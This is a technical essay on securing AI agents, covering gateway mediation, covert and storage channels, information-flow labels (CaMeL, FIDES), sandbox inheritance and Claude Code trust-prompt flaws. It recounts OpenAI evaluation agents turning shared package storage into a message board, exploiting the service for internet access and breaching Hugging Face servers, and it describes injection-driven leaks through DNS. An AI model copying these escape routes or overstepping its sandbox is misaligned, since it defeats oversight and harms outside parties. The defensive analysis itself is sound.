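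The policy applies only to traffic that goes through the endpoint. The customer has to set up routing and name lookup so that requests from its offices take that path. Requests to AWS services in other regions could still bypass the policy, so the customer may need another mechanism to control them. The policy may also need exceptions for a business partner's storage and for software updates that machines download without credentials.

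Google's service perimeter can also address this problem by checking who owns the destination. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) describes an attacker who tells an agent to copy a dataset into an outside project. The copy passes the firewall because it looks like ordinary encrypted traffic to a Google database service, and it passes the identity check because the account is authorised. The perimeter blocks it because the receiving project belongs to someone else. Bhangale is a product manager for the perimeter service and offers this as an illustration, without test results. The reasoning is sound, though, and the perimeter can stop an agent from using the company's own valid identity to send data out, which a credential check would miss.

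AWS combines these ideas into the goal of letting only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. The attacker's upload in the Cowork case would have failed both the identity and resource conditions, because the key and the storage belonged to an outsider. A list of domain names can't express either condition.

*Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a related control that Anthropic now offers for a company's whole network. The company's network proxy adds a header to each request listing the organisations whose accounts are allowed, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other account, including those made with API keys. The header gives Anthropic's servers the information they lacked in the Cowork case. To add the header, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which some companies will be reluctant to do.

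In its instructions for the government version, Anthropic explains that requests that bypass the proxy carry no header and face no restriction, so a company using this control must force its devices to connect through the proxy. The proxy must also replace any header of the same name that a client supplies. If it only adds its own, a client may be able to get around the restriction, and nobody notices the mistake because ordinary traffic still works. To check for this, Anthropic recommends that the administrator set the proxy to permit only an organisation the company doesn't own, then have a client send its own header naming the company's real organisation. If the proxy replaces the client's header, Anthropic still refuses the request.

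### What a gateway's log can prove

Suppose the gateway's log for one week contains 10,000 model calls, each with a recorded check and verdict. An auditor can't tell from the log what share of the company's model calls were checked, because it doesn't record calls that bypassed the gateway. The log would be the same whether agents made 10,000 calls, all of which were checked, or 12,500, of which only 80% were.

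Saltzer and Schroeder gave the related example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but the damage will show the owner that someone did. Calls that bypass a gateway cause no damage that would reveal them, and the gateway's log still looks complete.

To estimate the second figure, the company needs records that the gateway doesn't produce.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
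|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing and usage figures | Use charged to the company's accounts beyond what the gateway logged | Calls under anyone else's account |
| Provider's access log | Calls under an identity other than the gateway's | Calls under anyone else's account; which program called, if several share a key |
| Network log | Connections to a provider from machines other than the gateway | The credential and content of encrypted traffic; machines outside the company's network |

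Suppose the provider's usage figures show 12,100 calls on the company's account, 2,100 more than the gateway logged. Some of the extra calls may have an innocent explanation, such as the gateway logging a call once but sending it again after the provider failed to answer. The remaining 400 of the 12,500 calls went through an outsider's account, as in the Cowork case, so they appear in neither record. A network log might show them as connections from a machine that had no reason to contact the provider.

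Calls can bypass the gateway even when its total matches the provider's. Suppose the gateway receives 10,000 calls and answers 300 of them from stored replies, so it sends only 9,700 to the provider. If another 300 calls go around the gateway, the provider's total will also be 10,000. Comparing individual requests is therefore much safer than comparing totals.

The comparison works best if only the gateway uses its identity, because any call under another identity then stands out. Microsoft notes that Azure OpenAI's access logs can't tell programs apart unless they use distinct identities, and that its standard usage metrics are delayed. The metrics can therefore help find a bypass afterwards but not stop it. The equivalent record on AWS is CloudTrail, an audit log that AWS recommends monitoring for unintended use of a customer's resources and networks.

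Network logs are worth checking even in companies that run no agents. Microsoft (2025) found malware in a victim's network that communicated with its operators through OpenAI's API. The intruders had been in the network for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*.

### A provider key in the wrong hands

Anthropic has also had trouble controlling access to its own models. Its August 2026 risk report describes an incident on the platforms where outside contractors rate and label model output. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. This access remained open for several weeks,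 and Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026.

The key gave the contractors access that their assignments didn't, which is a risk with any credential that works for whoever holds it. Contractors' chats on the same platforms also ran without the filters against biological weapons, a more basic gap in mediation. Anthropic's February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the company has since revised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Someone comparing the gateway's log with the provider's records can check a platform only if they know it exists.

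The August report also describes a separate permission bypass. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report from a security perspective, Anthropic could not confirm its view of the incident because it had no monitoring record to check. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

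## Complete mediation and side channels through permitted services

A company can close every direct route to the outside and leave its support agent connected only to services the company runs. Those services usually have outside connections of their own, so if the agent can get one of them to pass information on, the information leaves by a side channel, a path that no rule covers. The gateway may have checked the agent's request to the service but have no control over what the service does next.

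### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty on shared computers. A customer runs someone else's program and gives it confidential data to work on. The operating system can stop the program from reading the customer's other files, but the program may still pass the data it received to the program's owner. Such a leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

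Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Others use things that most people wouldn't think of as messages. The owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the program could encode a few bits of the data in the amount. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program running at the same time could read the changes in speed as a signal.

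Lampson divided the paths through which a program can leak data into storage channels, which the program can write and an outsider can read; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service; and covert channels, which were not meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2025 case in which planted instructions could make Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leak secrets through the DNS lookups that a permitted network command triggered.

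Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent all of this, but Lampson considered that rule quite impractical. He proposed a weaker one, which he called transitivity. Any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it not to leak the data or help the caller leak it. Suppose the support agent may use an internal translation service that can fetch web pages. The company then has to cut off the service's web access or establish that an agent can't misuse it.

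Applying the rule requires a list of channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, but he thought it was at least plausible to enumerate them and block each one. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

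Lampson also mentioned an easier option, which is to accept a covert channel but limit its capacity. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years to leak, but a 240-bit access key would take four minutes.

### Services with more authority than their callers

A permitted service is especially useful to an agent if it has rights the agent lacks, but it can then become a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, the operators gave the compiler a licence to write anywhere in that directory, which also contained the company's billing file.

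Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The operating system applied its rule correctly. The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, but couldn't indicate which one it was using for a particular request. Hardy found that the obvious repairs didn't work well. If the compiler refused all file names in that directory, it would turn away users with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared.

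Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and authorises its use. To direct output to a file, the user must give the compiler a capability for that file, and an ordinary user has none for the billing file. The compiler uses a separate capability to write its statistics, so it can't confuse the user's authority with its own.

The support agent's database tool is in the compiler's position if its account can read every customer's record and neither the gateway nor the database checks which customer the agent is serving. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, formally define the problem and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence what a trusted program does. Checking one action at a time isn't designed to detect such influence.

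### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to debug a local application and email a report to a teammate. The agent has good reason to read the application's files and to email the teammate, so a gateway would allow both. But the report contains sensitive data from the files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate, because it allows or denies a request for access but doesn't govern what happens to the information afterwards.

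A gateway can do better if it keeps the session history that Errico recommends. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this rule. It starts in "no file read", moves permanently to "file read" at the first read, and from then on blocks all sends. The rule would have prevented the leak to the teammate, but it would also have blocked a report with nothing sensitive in it.

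Schneider proved that this kind of overblocking is unavoidable. He considered all mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and stop it before it breaks a policy, a class that includes reference monitors, firewalls, and gateways that only allow or block. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run passes or fails the policy on its own and every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. Policies of this kind are called safety properties. "The agent may not read this file" is one, because a run violates it as soon as the agent tries to read the file.

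The requirement that "the output must not reveal the secret" is not a safety property. For example, programs A and B each hold a secret bit and publish another bit. In A, the published bit is independent of the secret, so all four combinations can occur. In B, the published bit always equals the secret.

| Secret bit | Published bit | Possible in program A | Possible in program B |
|---|---|---|---|
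| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only program B reveals the secret, but every run of B is also a possible run of program A. A monitor watching a run with secret 1 and output 1 observes the same thing in both programs, so it can't allow the run in A and stop it in B. To determine whether information flowed, it would need to know which other runs were possible.

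A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property that rules them out along with some harmless behaviour. Schneider notes the extreme case of a policy that permits no runs at all, so the practical task is to find a stricter policy that blocks as little legitimate work as possible. Several monitors used together enforce all their policies at once, but each adds its own unnecessary refusals.

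Some mechanisms fall outside Schneider's class. Basin (2012) notes that other researchers proposed more powerful monitors that can insert or suppress actions, which resemble a gateway that edits calls. Compilers also fall outside the class, because they can analyse all of a program's possible runs before it is executed.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses this approach for agents that act by writing code. Text from a classified file arrives in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any operation on it that has outside effects. If the agent tries to print the text, its output contains a row of asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the real content. A separate, trusted model can read the text and answer questions about it, but its answers stay in the wrapper too. The method works only if the agent writes in a language that the compiler checks, so it wouldn't cover an agent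 with an ordinary shell.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control is the usual way to make a policy stricter without making it impractical. The system labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as programs copy and combine the data, and checks the label against a policy before the data leaves. The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites as a source for current designs.

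Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Each label lists who may read the data (confidentiality) and records whether the data comes from a trusted source (integrity). When a program combines two items, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both. That text counts as trusted only if both documents do.

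For the support agent, the labels might be as follows.

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket | The customer and staff | No |
| Staff note about suspected fraud | Staff only | Yes |
| Reply drafted from both | Staff only | No |

Costa and colleagues describe two checks that can run before each tool call. The confidentiality check releases data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. It would stop the agent from emailing this reply to the customer, however the reply was worded. This check can't prevent a prompt injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the injection can achieve. The integrity check allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it.

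Every reply the support agent sends depends on a ticket that is untrusted because the customer wrote it. If sending an email counts as a consequential action, the integrity check will block every reply.

A language model makes this much worse, because it processes its whole context together. In an ordinary program, one can follow a value from one variable to the next. Nobody has an equally reliable way to determine which parts of the context influenced a model's sentence, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. After the model reads 20 documents, everything it writes carries the restrictions of all 20, even a "thank you". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* uses the older term "label creep" and warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automated rules for relaxing labels.

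Such rules allow either declassification, which releases a particular piece of secret data, or endorsement, which lets the system treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Someone has to authorise each exception, and deciding when this is safe is a longstanding problem. For example, a digital signature can establish that documentation came from a known company, but not that its instructions are safe to follow.

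Researchers are also trying to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe identifying the messages that influenced an answer and having the model rewrite it from those alone, so that the new answer needs to carry only those messages' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing or altering an input and measuring how the model's actions change, but considers reliable label tracking through a model an open problem.

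### How CaMeL and FIDES keep data away from the planner

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, largely avoid the problem by preventing the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted data. Both build on Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An injection can make the quarantined model return a false answer, but can't make it send anything.

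*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) explains how the privileged model can use the quarantined model's results without reading them. For example, the quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it in a variable. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to send a message to the address in that variable, and ordinary software fills in the address when it makes the call.

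In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this type of design with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has another model format the entries and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't change the recipient or add another action, because the program was written before anything read the entry.

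This still leaves the contents of the email unprotected, so CaMeL adds labels. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted form of Python. According to TechSpot, the interpreter traces where each value came from and can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on these checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks.

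FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the label of the planning model's context. If adding the result wouldn't make the context's label stricter, the model reads the result directly. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, to keep the context's label from becoming stricter.

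Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The emails go into a variable, a quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, and the planning model puts that second variable's name in the message field of the send call. FIDES checks each field's label separately, so a policy can require that the recipient come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message. A similar policy would let the support agent answer its tickets.

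Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden data before it can choose the next step. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and it records the format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for a planted instruction, so a policy may allow actions based on it. The answer can still be wrong, and that can do damage if, for example, a payment depends on an answer drawn from a stranger's email.

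Other tasks don't fit this format. If the user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the planning model has to read the tasks to plan the work. The context then takes on the tasks' label, and the policy may block the tools they require.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the plan-first approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including branches for different situations, before a quarantined model reads any screenshot. The planner must therefore anticipate what the screen might show.

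### Where the tracking stops

FIDES stops data from flowing directly into a call that the policy forbids, but an observer can still draw conclusions from the agent's decisions. If the support agent emails a customer only when a fraud note exists, the customer learns about the note from the email's arrival, even if the text is harmless. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately. Preventing such inferences would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret, which is Schneider's "no sending after reading" rule. FIDES also doesn't cover signals in the timing of calls or the length of network packets.

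CaMeL tracks some decisions, so its interpreter can refuse to send an email if the program's choice to send it depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. One is that the interpreter updates labels only on the branch that runs, but a variable left unchanged because the program skipped a step can also reveal information. Researchers have known about this flaw in run-time tracking since the 1970s.

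The other gap is in the code around the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks information through the loop. Leaking one bit would be tolerable, but repeated attempts can reveal more of the secret. Careful tracking inside a component therefore gives little assurance if the surrounding code can leak information.

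Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A computer-checked proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Exceptions to the labels on untrusted data must be explicit in the program, so a reviewer can find them. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

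Memory also makes data harder to track, because an agent may save a note and use it in an email days later, when labels that last only for a session are gone. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) built a test of 400 scenarios that includes such delayed flows, rewritten text, and untrusted text that only influences which tool the agent calls. FIDES scored 0.52 and their own system, NeuroTaint, scored 0.93 on a measure that combines missed flows with false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

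Cai and colleagues designed the comparison test around the flows NeuroTaint was meant to find. NeuroTaint also works on logs after the agent has finished, so it can help explain a leak but not block it. Still, the missed flows show why labels need to stay attached to stored data. *SPA* (2026) presents an agent designed around this need, which applies information-flow control to data it keeps between user requests.

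### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 escaped their restrictions through a permitted service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran training tasks and evaluations in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Many of these had no internet access, and agents in separate runs were not supposed to communicate. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact an internal package service. The service could download packages from the internet, and it had storage that many runs could read and write.

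On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the storage asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own, and the storage became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't have to exploit a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that allowed writing to the service. The message board was a storage channel of the kind Lampson had put near the top of his list.

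By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them make the package service send requests to any internet address. This made the service a confused deputy, because it used its own outside access for callers who had none. The agents posted what they learned on the message board, which made discoveries from one run available in others.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the package service in an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make.

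Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another part of the service's storage where they could leave messages, and another flaw that gave them internet access. The repairs had closed specific routes, but the service still combined outside access with storage that separate runs could write to. Lampson had written that the main obstacle to closing storage channels is identifying every kind of storage.

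The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents looked for answers on Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, they used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

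Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert the same day finally led to a full investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that the grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

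*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that OpenAI's setup broke three principles:

- Complete mediation failed because OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service could make for them.
- Secure information flow failed because the shared storage connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart.
- Least privilege failed because agents could turn access for fetching packages into access to the whole internet.

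Someone applying Lampson's transitivity rule could have identified the weakness without knowing the particular flaws. The sandboxes were confined but could call the package service, which was not confined, so OpenAI was trusting a large, general-purpose product never to relay anything for an agent. Because the controls had such a gap, this incident doesn't settle the wider dispute over whether any outside controls can contain very capable models.

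### Missing monitors and repairs

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. The evaluation also lacked the automatic reviewer that checks risky tool calls in OpenAI's coding product.

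OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since some agents wrote openly about attacking a third party. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The evaluation continued after the security tool raised an alert on 27 June.

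The later repairs address both problems. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole groups of evaluations quickly.

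OpenAI is putting high-risk code in virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Additional controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact. Its new rule for high-risk workloads forbids both direct and indirect internet access.

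These workloads may still use a cached internet service when a task needs it. OpenAI will have to watch that exception closely, because on 26 May agents in an unrelated workload used the company's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to the wider internet.

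## Processes and subagents that an agent starts

The OpenAI agents escaped through a service that was already running. An agent with a shell can also start new programs. Suppose the company lets its support agent run scripts to analyse the error logs that customers attach to tickets. The gateway checks the tool call that starts a script. The script can then start other programs, leave one running in the background or schedule one to run at night, all without another tool call.

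### Checking a command and restricting a process

A hook in Claude Code can block a tool call, but can't follow what a command does once it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that attackers exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. Agents can also do this during ordinary work, because they increasingly write, run and discard short scripts.

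Claude Code checks its deny rules against the command as written, according to Anthropic's security documentation. If the support agent runs a script that contains a forbidden command, the rule doesn't match and so doesn't block it. The same kind of matching is much safer for exemptions. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run outside its sandbox, and a script that calls one of them doesn't match the list, so the script stays inside the sandbox.

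Operating-system restrictions apply to a running process and to every process it starts. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses such restrictions for shell commands. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. On Linux, it has no network connection of its own. It can connect only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against an allowlist, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect at all. Anthropic points out that these limits hold even when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

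### Where inheritance stops

A process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it, so a sandboxed agent can escape its restrictions by getting a program outside the sandbox to start a process for it. For example, Docker runs software in containers and has rights that a sandboxed command lacks. If the command can reach Docker's control channel, it can have Docker start a container. Anthropic warns that allowing this contact effectively gives the command access to the whole machine. Docker is then a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler.

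A sandboxed program can also leave a file for an unrestricted program to run later. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes such a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. The sandbox failed to protect one of the project's settings files if the file didn't exist when the session started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run with the user's full rights when Claude Code next started. The sandbox restricted the code and all its child processes, but it didn't restrict the hook because the next session started it.

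By October 2026, the sandbox denied writes to the files from which Claude Code loads settings and code, including its list of scheduled tasks, and to shell start-up files in the working folder. No allow rule can exempt these files, although a user can switch off file isolation. If a protected file doesn't exist, the Linux version puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs. If something kills the session before it cleans up, this placeholder remains and can stop the user from saving settings. NVIDIA likewise recommends blocking an agent's changes to such files, with no option for a user to approve them.

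The sandbox also leaves out much of the agent program. Hooks and local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access, and the built-in file tools follow permission rules instead. So a company may restrict every script its agent runs and still have an unrestricted tool server on the same machine. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine if a company wants one boundary around everything.

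Hooks have similar gaps between tools. Claude Code's Monitor tool runs shell commands, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation, a hook set for Bash, the main shell tool, has covered Monitor only since version 2.1.314. An administrator who wrote a hook to check shell commands could reasonably have assumed that it checked all of them.

### Anthropic's isolation designs

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before every write, shell command or network connection. The sandbox reduced these prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the boundary need much less supervision. Anthropic also published the sandbox's code so that others could inspect it.

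A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again without restrictions. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a model-based check reviews the request, or it goes ahead without review. A rule that approves a command also approves its unsandboxed retry, which a user may not have intended. Administrators can turn off unsandboxed retries. If they don't, a planted instruction or a tired user's approval can cause the outside process to lift the restriction, so that process and whoever answers its prompts belong to the trusted computing base.

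Anthropic took a stricter approach with Cowork, whose users are less likely to understand shell commands. The first version ran everything in the virtual machine, including the harness, which Anthropic calls the agent loop. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so an instruction hidden in a document couldn't cause one to run a command there. Claude could still damage the folder the user had shared.

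Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept code execution inside, because a failure of the virtual machine to start had made the whole product unusable. Claude can now respond and help with the problem when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still restricts file and network access for any code the agent runs. This is reasonable for that code, but the loop handles text from strangers, and the virtual machine no longer contains the damage if the loop has a flaw. A company would also have to make sure the loop can't start programs outside the virtual machine on the model's behalf.

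Moving local tool servers out of the virtual machine was probably the larger concession. Inside it, they were hard to audit, and updates to the machine could break them. Some also had to run on the user's computer to work with local programs such as databases. Outside, they are more reliable and easier to inspect, but the machine's restrictions no longer apply to them. If Cowork's agent deletes a file through a local tool server, for example, the file restrictions on the agent's code don't prevent it. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to permit.

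### Isolation and visibility

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers. It records which programs run and what they do, so that a security team can investigate or stop an attack. This software cannot monitor the programs inside Cowork's virtual machine, so the security team's tools show only that one virtual machine is running.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that collecting records afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Its account of planted instructions shows that when such an instruction leads an agent to leak data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised call. Live monitoring might miss the leak too, but it would give the team a chance to connect the call with other activity on the computer and intervene.

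The security software can observe more of what happens in a lighter sandbox, because the sandbox's processes run on the computer's own operating system. This also exposes that system's kernel to whatever code the agent runs, so a flaw in the kernel could let the code escape. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine for this reason. Installing a monitor inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but the monitor would share the machine with the code it watches, as Cowork's second proxy does.

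### Project settings that took effect before the trust prompt

A coding agent often works in a folder that someone else prepared. The folder may contain settings that add hooks, start tool servers or change where the agent sends its requests. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change. As Claude Code started, and before it asked whether to trust the folder, it read the project's settings and ran a hook that an attacker had put there.

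Public records describe several flaws of this type:

- According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, a bug in the trust prompt let a project's code run before the user accepted. Version 1.0.111 fixed it.
- MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) concerns plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs software packages. A project's plugins could run before the user accepted, until version 1.0.39.
- NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) describes a project setting that redirected Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent requests there before asking about trust, which could reveal the user's API key. Version 2.0.65 fixed this.

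The redirection flaw is relevant to gateways because companies can use the same setting to send Claude Code's model calls through a gateway. If a company relied on that setting alone, a downloaded project might have been able to replace the gateway's address with its own.

Check Point, the security company that reported the hook and redirection flaws, called them critical and warned that a stolen key could expose files shared by a whole team. GitHub gave the redirection flaw a more moderate severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which appears on NIST's page for the flaw. The attacker needed someone to open a malicious project, but many developers routinely review strangers' projects.

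In all these cases, the trust check came too late. Saltzer and Schroeder required mediation to cover initialization, but here the program acted on a stranger's instructions while it was still starting. Anthropic fixed this by waiting to read and run project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. It now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

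Users could also misunderstand what they were accepting. The prompt asked whether they trusted the files in the folder but did not make clear that Claude Code could then run those files without further confirmation. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reports that Anthropic fixed this by rewording the warning.

This type of flaw appeared again in March 2026. According to GitLab, a project's settings could select a permissive mode that made Claude Code skip the trust prompt, so an untrusted folder could disable the check on itself. Until version 2.1.238, Claude Code also loaded tool servers defined in a project's subagent files without checking whether the project was trusted. Each new feature that reads project files needs to wait for the trust decision, and it is easy to miss one.

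Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a broader version of the repair in Gemini CLI, a similar agent. Until the user trusts a folder, the program doesn't connect to tool servers or load the project's environment variables and custom commands. Its trust prompt also lists the hooks, servers and changed settings it found. To make that list, the program has to read untrusted files before the user decides whether to trust the folder. This can be safe if the program only displays what it finds, but if the code that reads the files has a flaw, an attacker could still exploit it before the trust check.

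A prompt doesn't help when nobody is there to answer it. According to Anthropic's documentation as of 29 November 2026, unattended Claude Code sessions automatically trust hooks in settings files. A company that runs the agent unattended on outsiders' projects therefore needs to inspect the projects' settings files beforehand or isolate the whole program.

### What a subagent should inherit

The support agent might start a subagent to search old tickets for similar complaints. If the subagent uses its parent's credential and nothing else identifies it, the gateway can't distinguish their calls. A better design would give the subagent its own identity, with a recorded link to its parent and the customer they are serving. The gateway could then let the subagent read old tickets but not send email, and an administrator could revoke its access without stopping the parent. Cowork's session tokens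 already work somewhat like this, since they carry reduced rights and Anthropic can cancel them separately from the user's credential. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users.

The subagent should also have no more rights than its parent, or the parent could escape a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. Its calls need to go into the same log, or at least into one that an investigator can connect to the parent's. Claude Code meets much but not all of this standard. The table gives its behaviour as Anthropic documented it on 29 November 2026, apart from the sandbox entry, which dates from 21 October.

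| Control | What reaches the subagent | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | A rule in the settings that denies a command applies to subagents too | The rule still matches only the command's text |
| Hooks | Hooks from settings files, organisation policy and plugins check subagents' tool calls | Anthropic notes an exception for the built-in subagent that fetches web pages |
| Permission mode | The parent's mode, if the subagent's definition doesn't set one | A definition can sometimes choose a looser mode; if the parent's mode is permissive, a stricter choice has no effect |
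| Sandbox | The parent's configuration | Separate background sessions follow their own settings |
| Tool servers | Those available to the parent | A definition can add others, subject to organisation policy |
| Starting more subagents | At most three layers by default | A subagent's own list of permitted types has no effect |
| Records | A separate identifier and transcript | Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default |

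The permission mode comes closest to breaking the rule that a subagent should have no more rights than its parent. Even if the main agent has to ask before editing files, a subagent's definition can let the subagent edit them without asking. One exception is that Claude Code, from version 2.1.267, doesn't let a definition turn off permission prompts in this situation.

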